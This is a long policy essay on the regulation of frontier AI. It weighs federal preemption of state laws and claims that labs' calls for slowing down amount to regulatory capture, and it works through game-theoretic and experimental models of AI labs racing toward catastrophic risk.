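The case for a federal override of state AI laws is that companies can't sensibly obey fifty sets of rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute about Cantwell's framework, argues that a federal law must displace the states' because a patchwork is costly, confusing and self-defeating. That worry is reasonable for AI regulation in general but weaker for the frontier laws passed so far, which closely resemble each other. A lab that reports every serious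 accident within New York's 72 hours will usually meet California's 15-day deadline as well.

States matter to a cautious lab because they have written its practice into law. A federal override could erase those laws, but a strong federal law would give the lab the common rule it needs.

Anthropic's position has moved between these two considerations. Its June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. Even then, states would keep control of matters such as child safety and consumer protection. Mowshowitz favors almost the opposite division. He sees room for a single national rule on child safety, deepfakes and content labels, but wants states free to act on frontier models, where the danger is greatest. October's draft offered to displace some state laws, but Amodei came closer to Mowshowitz's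 view in his November essay. He wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

### Restraint or the lead?

The guest list for the Accord shows that a company did not need to be cautious to join these negotiations. Executives from Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which had not slowed down, signed beside Amodei, whom Basu describes as a bogeyman to Trump's supporters. Anthropic's caution did not get him invited or get a speed limit into the text. The companies invited were large and important to American AI, and the president could hardly have announced an industry agreement without them.

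A lab doesn't have to be first to be included in discussions about the rules; being near the front seems to be enough. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, which had released its first Claude model only four months earlier. Amodei writes in a footnote to his November essay that the Race to the Top still works for a lab that is not in the lead, though less powerfully.

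According to Hashim, Anthropic's theory is that leading on AI gives the company influence in Washington, which it can use to argue for safety. If that is right, slowing down may make the lab more believable, but the lab may also lose the position that made people listen. The influence term in the inequality, I, can therefore be negative.

Suppose a good common rule would be worth $10 billion to a lab. If the lab races and stays near the front, it has a 20% chance of securing that rule. If it slows down and stays near the front, its credibility raises the chance to 25%, but if it slows down and drops out of the leading group, the chance falls to 5%. Slowing down is therefore worth $0.5 billion in influence (the figure assumed earlier) if the lab keeps its place, and costs it $1.5 billion if it does not. The expected gain and loss cancel when the chance of dropping out is one in four. These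 percentages are guesses, and the extra 5 points for credibility are the most doubtful, since the record of 2026 contains no rule that a lab clearly won by waiting.

A short delay probably keeps a lab's risk of dropping out of the frontier group well below one in four. In November, OpenAI matched Anthropic's best model about a week after that model's release, and legislators still had just as much reason to listen to Amodei.

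## Is the call for slower progress a way to protect the leading companies?

A lab that legislators listen to can ask for rules that make AI safer or for rules that hold back its competitors, and a single law may do both. Many critics think the leading labs mainly want protection from competitors. If so, those labs gain more from influence than the safety benefits suggest, though that extra gain harms the public. But a protective law would benefit a lab even if it never slowed down, so the desire for protection explains lobbying better than it explains a lab's decision to delay its own model.

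### How a rule can protect the companies it restrains

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He reasoned that companies are more likely to organise than the public because each has more at stake. A rule that moves $1 billion from 100 million households to five companies costs each household $10 and brings each company $200 million, so the companies hire lobbyists while few households notice. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to use it to keep out newcomers. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not approved a new major carrier since 1938.

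Stigler also tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. They also allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better. Private interests and a sensible concern for road surfaces had both shaped the rule, so it is hard to infer a motive from the rule alone.

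Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a subtler method in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, as long as the measure hurts its competitors more. They then sell less or charge more, which lets the company raise its own price. In simplified form, it gains when

ΔP > ΔC

where ΔP is the rise in the price it can charge and ΔC the rise in its own cost per unit. A company that cuts prices to drive out a rival loses money first and may never get it back. Raising the rival's costs can pay immediately, even if the rival survives.

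A compliance cost that is the same for every company can protect the leading ones. Suppose a safety law costs each lab $50 million a year for auditors, lawyers and testing. A lab with $80 billion in annual sales, roughly Anthropic's rate in October 2026, takes in that much in about five and a half hours. A small lab with $200 million in sales and $30 million in profit would instead lose $20 million a year, and it closes. If half of the small lab's sales move to the large lab, which keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar as profit, the large lab gains $60 million a year and is $10 million better off after paying for compliance. If ten such labs close, it is $550 million better off.

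The effect depends on how legislators design the rule:

| Rule | Large lab pays | Small lab pays | Small lab's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million for every lab | $50 million (0.06% of sales) | $50 million (25% of sales) | $20 million loss |
| $50 million, but only for labs with sales above $500 million | $50 million | Nothing | $30 million profit |
| Liability that costs 0.5% of sales on average | $400 million | $1 million | $29 million profit |

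The last row is an average, and one bad accident could still bankrupt the small lab.

Audit costs would do little to protect Anthropic from its largest rivals, because Google, OpenAI and Meta could all easily pay $50 million. A lab would need a different kind of rule to hold them back, such as a limit on how fast anyone may advance or a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and run.

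### What the critics suspect

In October 2025, long before lab leaders proposed pacing, David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". After Amodei's first essay, the blogger Trent (2026) repeated the phrase in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* and argued that a plan to slow the frontier while denying chips to China makes sense only as a plan to slow everyone except the leading companies.

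In his dare to the labs, Sacks also accused them of wanting to fix the pace among themselves. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), by the columnist Erick Erickson in The Patriot Post, quotes him telling the labs to stop pretending they needed an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel". Sacks also disputed the independence of METR, the nonprofit that Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

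In an ordinary cartel, companies agree to sell less so that the price rises. AI labs could instead gain by agreeing to do less research. Each lab spends part of its training budget just to keep up with the others, so if they all cut back together, each could keep its rank and save the money or sell the compute to customers. The saving could be large, since Gan estimates that serving paying customers accounts for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending.

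*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose only reason to slow down is to avoid a disaster that would end both their profits. It assumes that development costs nothing and that both firms earn more when both advance. Slowing down together therefore always costs the firms money unless it prevents a disaster, so they have no motive to act as a cartel. The model doesn't answer Sacks, because real labs spend heavily on development and could have that motive.

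Fudenberg and Koh mention the worry that government intervention would mainly protect established firms. For this they cite the 2026 book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* by Cory Doctorow, a novelist and campaigner against technology monopolies, and Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz. In *Ben Horowitz*, a July podcast episode, Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discussed the push to restrict open models and what would happen if a handful of labs came to dominate AI. Horowitz considers open models critical for security and competition.

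His firm has money at stake too. Two days before the episode appeared, it was among 35 companies that signed an open letter warning Washington against over-regulating open models, according to Tech Policy Press's *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*. Microsoft also signed, so the dispute is not simply between small companies and large ones.

Erickson makes the argument about fixed costs most directly. He writes that a large company can easily afford an audit but a startup cannot, while liability grows with what a product does and would cost Anthropic more. He noticed that Amodei's September essay asked for audits but did not mention product liability. He thought Meta had the most to lose, because its open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, a gap he expected to close unless the government kept it open. Erickson had asked Anthropic's Claude to assemble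 this case and printed the result with few changes. It contains at least one error, crediting Dustin Moskovitz with leading Anthropic's first funding round, which Jaan Tallinn led, but this does not affect the point about fixed costs.

Dave Karpf, by contrast, wants more government involvement. He believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. His most detailed objection is that the embedded evaluators would lack the power of bank supervisors. The state requires banks to accept supervisors and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic could withdraw its invitation to an evaluator at any time.

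Pay is another problem. Karpf keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply for those jobs, and if their pay is raised to match, they will depend on funders with large stakes in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001.

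No lab could satisfy both Sacks and Karpf. A lab that slows down on its own is setting its own pace, which Karpf thinks no company should do, but if it asks the government to set the pace, Sacks will take that as confirmation of what he suspects.

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, assumes the labs are sincere. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) nonetheless argues that models have improved so quickly that they have created several business problems for the labs, which a slower pace would ease. He had expected labs to profit from the software that surrounds a model and lets it work as an agent. Then Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told him that Microsoft would use its own software and switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Labs with such customers have good reason to want time to make their products harder to leave. If Thompson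 is right, a common slowdown would benefit the leading labs commercially, whatever their leaders believe about catastrophe.

### Why a sincere lab might ask for the same rules

Apart from regulatory capture, some critics suspect that labs talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are, or to draw attention away from present harms. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, for instance, Barrett (2026) called the chief executives' warnings a misdirection play. The blogger Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that all these stories are clearly false, because people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or higher. Several researchers have also left the labs to give the same warnings, and some gave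 up valuable shares to do so.

Alexander adds that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could learn to cooperate. These statements are good evidence that he is sincere, but weaker evidence about particular rules, because a sincere person can still prefer the version of safety that suits his company.

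The labs' lobbying in 2025 does not fit the regulatory capture argument well. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that major AI companies were repeating the argument that regulation would help China, and that OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us". Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped fund the campaign for a single, light national rule. Someone who accepts Stigler's theory could reply that an industry can also acquire a weak federal law for its own benefit. But such a law protects labs from regulators, whereas critics of pacing say it protects them from competitors.

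A careful lab may also want a common rule because competition punishes it for being careful. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield set out this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They list five things that make a company more likely to cooperate on safety:

- It is more confident that others will cooperate.
- It expects to gain more if everyone does.
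- It loses less if it cooperates and others don't.
- It gains less by exploiting others' restraint.
- It expects less from a world in which nobody cooperates.

A law with real penalties makes rivals more likely to hold back and makes cheating less profitable. A lab that fears losing customers to a careless competitor therefore has an honest reason to ask for the law, and also a reason not to slow down before its rivals do.

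This weakens Sacks's dare as a test of motive, because a sincere lab might also refuse to slow down alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of sincere labs would slow down alone and 10% of insincere ones would do so for show. Someone who began with an even chance that a lab was sincere should lower it only to 44% if the lab refused, and raise it to 75% if the lab slowed down. As long as most sincere labs would also refuse, a refusal is only weak evidence of motive.

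A lab can also have an honest reason to want outside evaluators. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress until release, since it can build up a lead before its rival notices. Evaluators inside both companies would reveal that progress sooner. A lab that wanted to hold back, but only if its rival did too, would therefore want them.

A rule can also benefit the company that backs it and still reduce risk. The American company DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and aerosols that damage the ozone layer. It resisted limits for years, then supported an international agreement in 1986, when it was well placed to sell substitutes. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol the next year. The treaty probably helped DuPont, but it also led countries to phase out about 99% of the substances it controls, and the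 ozone layer is recovering.

The Civil Aeronautics Board's rules on new airlines, by contrast, protected existing airlines without making passengers any safer. In the Board's later years a separate agency handled air safety, and flying kept getting safer after Congress ended the Board's control over new airlines in 1978. Legislators can test each clause of an AI bill the same way, by asking whether anyone would be in more danger without it.

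### Four tests of motive

Such tests can only be applied to specific rules. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters claim benefits that would never appear. The proposals of autumn 2026 are specific enough to test roughly. A lab that mainly wants safety should be willing to act before anyone compels it, accept liability and outside inspection, and back rules that burden it at least as much as its rivals and exempt small newcomers.

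| Proposal | Did its backers act first? | Does it cost them most? | Liability and inspection | Small newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported | Yes, Anthropic had published its framework two years earlier | No, it changed little for labs with frameworks | Fines, but no duty to use outside checks | Exempt from the main duties below $500 million in revenue |
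| White House Accord | Anthropic did in part, by promising to admit evaluators | No | An outside auditor, but no penalties | Not covered |
| Amodei's five principles | In part | Mixed | Both | Exempt until they reach the frontier |
| OpenAI's principles | Its training delays followed safety failures | Only if OpenAI reaches a limit first | No enforcer named | Unaffected until they near a limit |

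Anthropic has partly met Sacks's dare to act first. Amodei reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, and it has delayed training its next model. But it has not adopted the general limit on the rate of progress that it wants for the industry. The steps it has taken also cost little compared with what a favourable law could be worth, so a company that mainly wanted protection could have taken them too.

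Another test is which companies a proposal would hurt most. This test is harder to fake, and Amodei's principles pass it only in part. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would hurt Anthropic badly because that research is central to its business plan, so proposing one is hard to explain as self-protection.

But Amodei would combine domestic rules with strict controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He would also block Chinese companies' remote access to data centres and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. These measures would do Anthropic little harm and would hold back the Chinese labs that compete with it. He argues that China could otherwise catch up while American labs slowed down. That may well be true, but a company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would make the same argument.

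How much a speed limit protects the leader also depends on its form. If every lab may advance only at the same fixed rate, the leader stays ahead for as long as the rule lasts. Under a rule that caps how capable a model may be until adequate safeguards are in place, the leader has to stop first and the others can catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI both favour caps of this kind, which protect a leader less, although their safety staff may also help them pass each threshold sooner than a smaller lab could.

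Amodei has at least partly answered the complaint in The Patriot Post about liability. In a passage of his November essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that regulation should not weaken existing tort law and that companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. This negligence standard largely matches current law, so Anthropic would not take on more liability than it already has. It would still not be liable for harm that reasonable care could not have prevented.

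Amodei has also moved closer to Karpf's position on inspection. In September, Karpf accused him of wanting the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing at the end of November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies" as a complete solution. The blocking powers he now proposes would back an evaluator with the power of the state. Karpf's worry about who pays evaluators remains, since Anthropic's leaked October draft would have let labs pay their own.

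The October draft does worse on this test than the November principles because it includes only a narrow power to stop models. Someone who had read only that draft would have good reason to agree with Sacks.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has pointed out that Amodei has consistently asked for lighter rules for small companies away from the frontier. California's revenue threshold removes much of the concern about fixed costs, because the small lab in the earlier example would not have to pay the $50 million. But a well-funded startup could train a dangerous model while its revenue was still close to zero, and the threshold would exempt it. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a startup run by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion in 2025, before it had a product to sell. Legislators can close this gap by basing the threshold on compute or capability,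 but the rule would then cover the sort of newcomer that might overtake the leaders.

An exemption for small companies also doesn't help a startup that builds on someone else's open model. If a safety rule made Meta stop releasing such models, the startup would have to buy from a closed lab, perhaps Anthropic. But a developer cannot recall an open model after people have downloaded it, so a careful legislator with no stake in Anthropic might want the same restriction. In that case, none of the four tests can distinguish concern for safety from a wish to protect the leading companies.

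Better evidence may come after the new Congress starts work on a bill in January, because Anthropic's lobbyists will have to decide which parts to defend and which to concede. Anthropic's October draft and Amodei's November principles differ most on how easily the government could stop a model. If the lobbyists give up the speed limit but keep the export controls, the critics will have a much stronger case.

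## Why might competition defeat restraint?

A lab can be sincere about safety and still keep racing, because the benefit of slowing down depends on what its rivals do. The break-even estimates for a single lab assumed that rivals would keep to their plans. According to Quartz, an essay Amodei published in January 2026 argued that the prize is so large that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. Several economists have tried to work out when that is true.

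### Two labs, two kinds of race

Suppose two equally strong labs, A and B, must each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, neither gains or loses anything. If one builds very advanced AI safely, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If there is a catastrophe, both lose 90, whoever causes it. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table shows Lab A's expected gain or loss at two levels of danger. Lab B's results are the same with the roles reversed.

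| What the labs do | Lab A's payoff if the risk of catastrophe is 5% | Lab A's payoff if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| A races, B holds back | 5 | −10 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| A holds back, B races | −14 | −26 |

At 5% risk, Lab A does better by racing whatever Lab B does. It gets 5 instead of 0 if B holds back, and loses 4.5 instead of 14 if B races. Lab B reasons the same way, so both race and each loses 4.5, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma people usually have in mind when they talk about an AI race.

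At 20% risk, Lab A loses 10 by racing alone, so it would rather hold back if B does too, but it would still race if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to chase a hare. The labs may end up both holding back or both racing, depending on what each expects the other to do.

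One game turns into the other at the point where racing alone stops paying. If W is the gain from winning, D the loss in a catastrophe and p the probability of one, that happens at

p* = W / (W + D)

which is 10% here. The loss from coming second does not appear in the formula, even though executives mention it more than any other reason for racing. It affects how much trust the labs need. At 20% risk, Lab A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to do the same. At 11%, just past the switch, it would need to be about 90% sure.

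A company that counted only money would stay in the prisoner's dilemma at much higher levels of danger, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. If winning would double the company's value, W equals D and the dilemma ends when the danger reaches 50%. If winning would multiply its value by five, the dilemma ends at 80%. For leaders who also count their own lives, their families or the company's mission, it will end at a much lower level of danger. So people who agree on the danger may still disagree about whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma, because they have different views of what a lab's leaders care about.

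### How a lead becomes safety

In the table, a lab either races or doesn't. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), probably the best-known model of an AI race, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman let each team choose a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will turn out safe. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins.

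A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1 a team dislikes a rival's victory as much as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose the teams can see each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning in that way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up will therefore leave the leader alone as long as

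s ≤ Δ / e

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can make its AI at most 30% likely to be safe without risking its lead. If enmity falls to 0.5, the limit rises to 60%. If the two labs are almost level, it is close to zero. This result makes Carlsmith's idea of burning a lead somewhat more precise. It is also discouraging for the labs of late 2026, whose leads have been short.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) found that danger tends to grow as more teams join the race. It also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. In their model the race happens only once, so a team can't reward a rival's caution or respond to its cheating. This explains the apparent conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that secrecy makes restraint harder.

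### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the risk of existential disaster but delays AGI's arrival. When the same industry resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

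The model also has a critical number of firms, above which they cut safety so far that the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. They race anyway because, as Wioletta Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Two of the three economists work at UChicago Harris, a public policy school.

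Suppose, as an invented example, that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it safely and nothing to the others, a catastrophe means a loss of 20 for everyone, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. The firm that builds AGI then expects −2 (an expected gain of 6 minus an expected loss of 8). If nobody built it, every firm would get 0. But if a rival will build it regardless, a firm that stays out expects −8, while one that joins the race with an even chance of winning expects −5. The firm therefore does better by joining, even though it expects to lose.

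Tan reaches a similar result for two rivals deciding when to deploy AGI. If a catastrophe would harm both of them equally whoever deployed first, each faces the same harm whether it deploys or waits, so both deploy as if the danger did not exist. Tan calls the cases where they deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". This region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because the danger makes deployment less valuable without making either rival wait. Tan also expects that smaller disasters would not deter them, since the prize for winning would remain intact.

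The same cancellation occurs in the two-lab table. Once B is racing at 20% risk, A is 8 points better off if it races too, however bad a catastrophe would be. But if B holds back, A's best choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Tan contrasts this result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a bad enough outcome makes mutual restraint stable. In that model the players decide whether to start racing, while Tan assumes they have already started.

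Tan's conclusion depends on two strong assumptions, that the rival is certain to deploy and that the lab's own haste does not make a catastrophe any more likely. If a second reckless lab does add to the danger, that added risk still counts against rushing.

Tan suggests closing the suicide region by making a careless developer liable for the catastrophe, or by sharing the winner's prize with the loser. In the two-player game, the liability would have to be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe. No lab could pay that much, which is the problem Shavell described with firms that owe more than they own, so sharing the prize looks more practical.

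Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are less gloomy. In their model, a firm can sometimes benefit from committing to spend more on safety and move more slowly. If rivals believe the commitment, they feel less pressure and slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. A promise the firm could quietly drop would not have this effect.

They also find that giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm has enough to spend on both speed and safety. Beyond the critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda as favouring a mix of policies that would limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The leading labs would presumably welcome such policies, which critics could cite as evidence of regulatory capture.

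### What a racing lab demands in return for a month

None of these models estimates how much faster competing labs go than they would under a common rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed attempt, and extends Gan's single-lab model to several competitors. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. Otherwise, every lab keeps some business value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize.

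| Symbol | Meaning | Value Gan uses |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| r | Discount rate: the value a payoff loses by arriving one month later | 0.25% a month |
| κ | Contest sensitivity: how much a head start helps | 0.075, so each month ahead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08 |
| π | The prize's share of the labs' combined final value | 0.5 |
| V | Value of a month: the fall in total hazard if every lab took a month longer | Depends on how fast the labs are going |

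The condition for slowing down follows in three steps:

1. **What the lab gains.** Each lab causes one Nth of the total hazard. If one lab takes a month longer, the total falls by V/N, which raises the lab's expected payoff by about the same percentage.
2. **What the lab loses.** Its payoff arrives a month later, which costs r. Its chance of winning the prize also falls, by about 1.7 percentage points from one in three, which costs it 2.5% of its expected payoff. The general formula for this second cost is κ(N − 1)π/N.
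3. **When the gain is large enough.** The lab accepts the month if V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With Gan's values, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, every lab takes the extra month together, so no lab's chance of winning changes. Together the labs also take all of the hazard into account, and they accept the month if V is at least r, which is 0.25%. A racing lab therefore needs 33 times as much safety to accept the same delay.

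Suppose total hazard would fall by 3% if all the labs took an extra month. They would gladly take it together, since the benefit would be 12 times the loss. But a lab that took the month alone would gain 1% and lose 2.75%, so no lab would do it alone.

Of the 8.3%, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from the hazard externality, and the remaining 7.5 from the contest for the prize. On these numbers, a lab races mainly because it fears losing to the others, and only slightly because it ignores the harm it does them.

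The next table shows what this implies for the same period of development as in Gan's single-lab simulation:

| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, if speed did not affect who won | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
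| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan's payoff formula gives each lab an expected value more than three times as high under the common rule as in the race. Self-interest alone would lead the labs to choose the rule if they could all be held to it. But the rule is so severe that it leaves almost no compute for capability research, and progress continues only because the labs keep adding chips.

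These figures are illustrations of how the model works, not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75% and the half of compute that goes to capability research are assumptions carried over from the single-lab simulation. Gan then chose κ so that devoting half of their compute to capability research would be the racing labs' best choice. The contest looks so important in the 8.3% partly because this choice of κ attributes to it whatever impatience and the externality could not explain.

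How much of the extra risk is due to the contest also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but if the hazard externality is removed first, only 39% of the gap is left to attribute to the contest. The two causes make each other worse, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger weighs every advantage of speed three times as heavily against it.

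If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the labs' demand falls from 33 times the common rule's to about 7 times, and the rule cuts the risk to 4%. Gan can't make the model fit if the risk from racing is below about 12%, which is still above the medians from surveys of AI researchers. This is because at 10%, a month of delay reduces the hazard so little that impatience and the externality alone would push labs beyond 50% research, so leaders who think the danger is that small would race even without a rival.

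### What one lab can achieve alone

Amodei's company has argued that a pause by a single lab would "change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. Gan tests this by holding one of his three labs to a lower research share and letting the other two respond. He does not report the last two columns below, but they follow from his formulas:

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' share (50% before) | Chance of catastrophe (75% before) | Chance if all three labs followed the rule | Restrained lab's chance of the prize (33% before) | Change in its expected payoff |
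|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% | −21% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 15% | −4% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% | −2% |

In each case the lab achieves 27% to 30% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound everyone, slightly less than the third that one lab in three might expect. Still, reducing the danger from 75% to 57% would save a great many lives, so "achieve little else" is too strong if the danger is anywhere near this large.

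When a lab holds back, its rivals get most of the benefit. If it nearly stops capability research, its own expected value falls by a fifth. Each rival's expected value more than doubles, because the rival is more likely to survive and has one fewer competitor.

A moderate slowdown reduces a lab's expected payoff much less. A lab that cuts its research share from 50% to 10% arrives about ten months later but loses only about 2% of its expected payoff, because the lower risk of catastrophe makes up for most of what it loses in the contest. This supports restraint, but only for leaders who believe the 75%. The estimate also leaves out lost revenue and depends on rivals slowing down a little in response. If they did not, the loss would be about 5%.

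Whether rivals slow down too depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs, N. Gan finds that when one lab slows slightly, its rivals also slow if the prize, divided by the value each lab keeps whether or not it wins, is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. When the prize is very large, a rival whose odds of winning have just improved has more to lose in a catastrophe and less to gain from extra speed. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. The threshold rises to 3 with three labs and 15 with five. A commitment to caution is therefore more likely to spread in a small industry, and may encourage rivals to speed up in a crowded one.

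Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, which does not slow the race because it leaves each lab free to choose its research share. Its audits could still reduce risk by making labs devote more compute to safety. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% of compute to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, slightly better than if one lab nearly stopped. Some of the benefit would be lost because labs respond to greater safety by racing harder, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4%.

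Full openness would work as well as the common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, each lab's research would speed up all of them equally. No lab could get ahead, so none would have a private reason to hurry. Gan treats this as a benchmark rather than a plan, because companies publish late and keep their best ideas secret, and anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

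### How people behave in a race

All these models assume that labs calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead reports an experiment that paired people recruited online as rival companies in a simple race. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

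A winner who had made only unsafe choices had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all earnings from the game, depending on the group. If half of the winner's choices had been unsafe, the chance was half as large. The final analysis covered 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People chose the unsafe option 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices. At a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later, people chose the unsafe option 64% of the time. According to the paper's analysis, the best strategy at 90% was to start safe and then copy the other player, and if both players had done that, neither would ever have chosen the unsafe option.

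The opponent's last move did predict unsafe play. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead appeared more likely to make another. The researchers had not planned either analysis, and they warn against interpreting the results as cause and effect.

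So the experiment supports a fear of reckless rivals more than a fear of falling behind. It may be mildly encouraging for a cautious lab, since people who copy unsafe moves also copy safe ones. But the players were competing for £2, and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. An executive whose mistakes would also hurt others has less reason to be careful than the players did.

### The rival outside the rule

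Chinese labs would not have to obey an American rule. Leavy (2026) raised this objection in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* when Amodei proposed pacing in September, and thought President Trump's instincts about the race were sounder. Axios had reported the same fear in July among American labs and policymakers, who saw openly downloadable Chinese models closing the gap.

The strength of the objection depends on the size of the American lead. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The lead in computing power is larger. Anthropic describes it as substantial, and *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts it at about tenfold. If China's compute doubled every six months, China would need about 20 months to reach the present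 American level. Chinese developers can make up part of that difference by learning from American models and research, which is probably one reason they trail by less in models than in computing power.

Amodei accepts that competition limits any slowdown. In September he proposed a way to gain extra time without giving up the American lead, and in November he rejected a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A slowdown on those terms can last only as long as the lead. Lifland wants a deal with China because of that limit, and he would pause first partly to show Beijing that the offer was serious.

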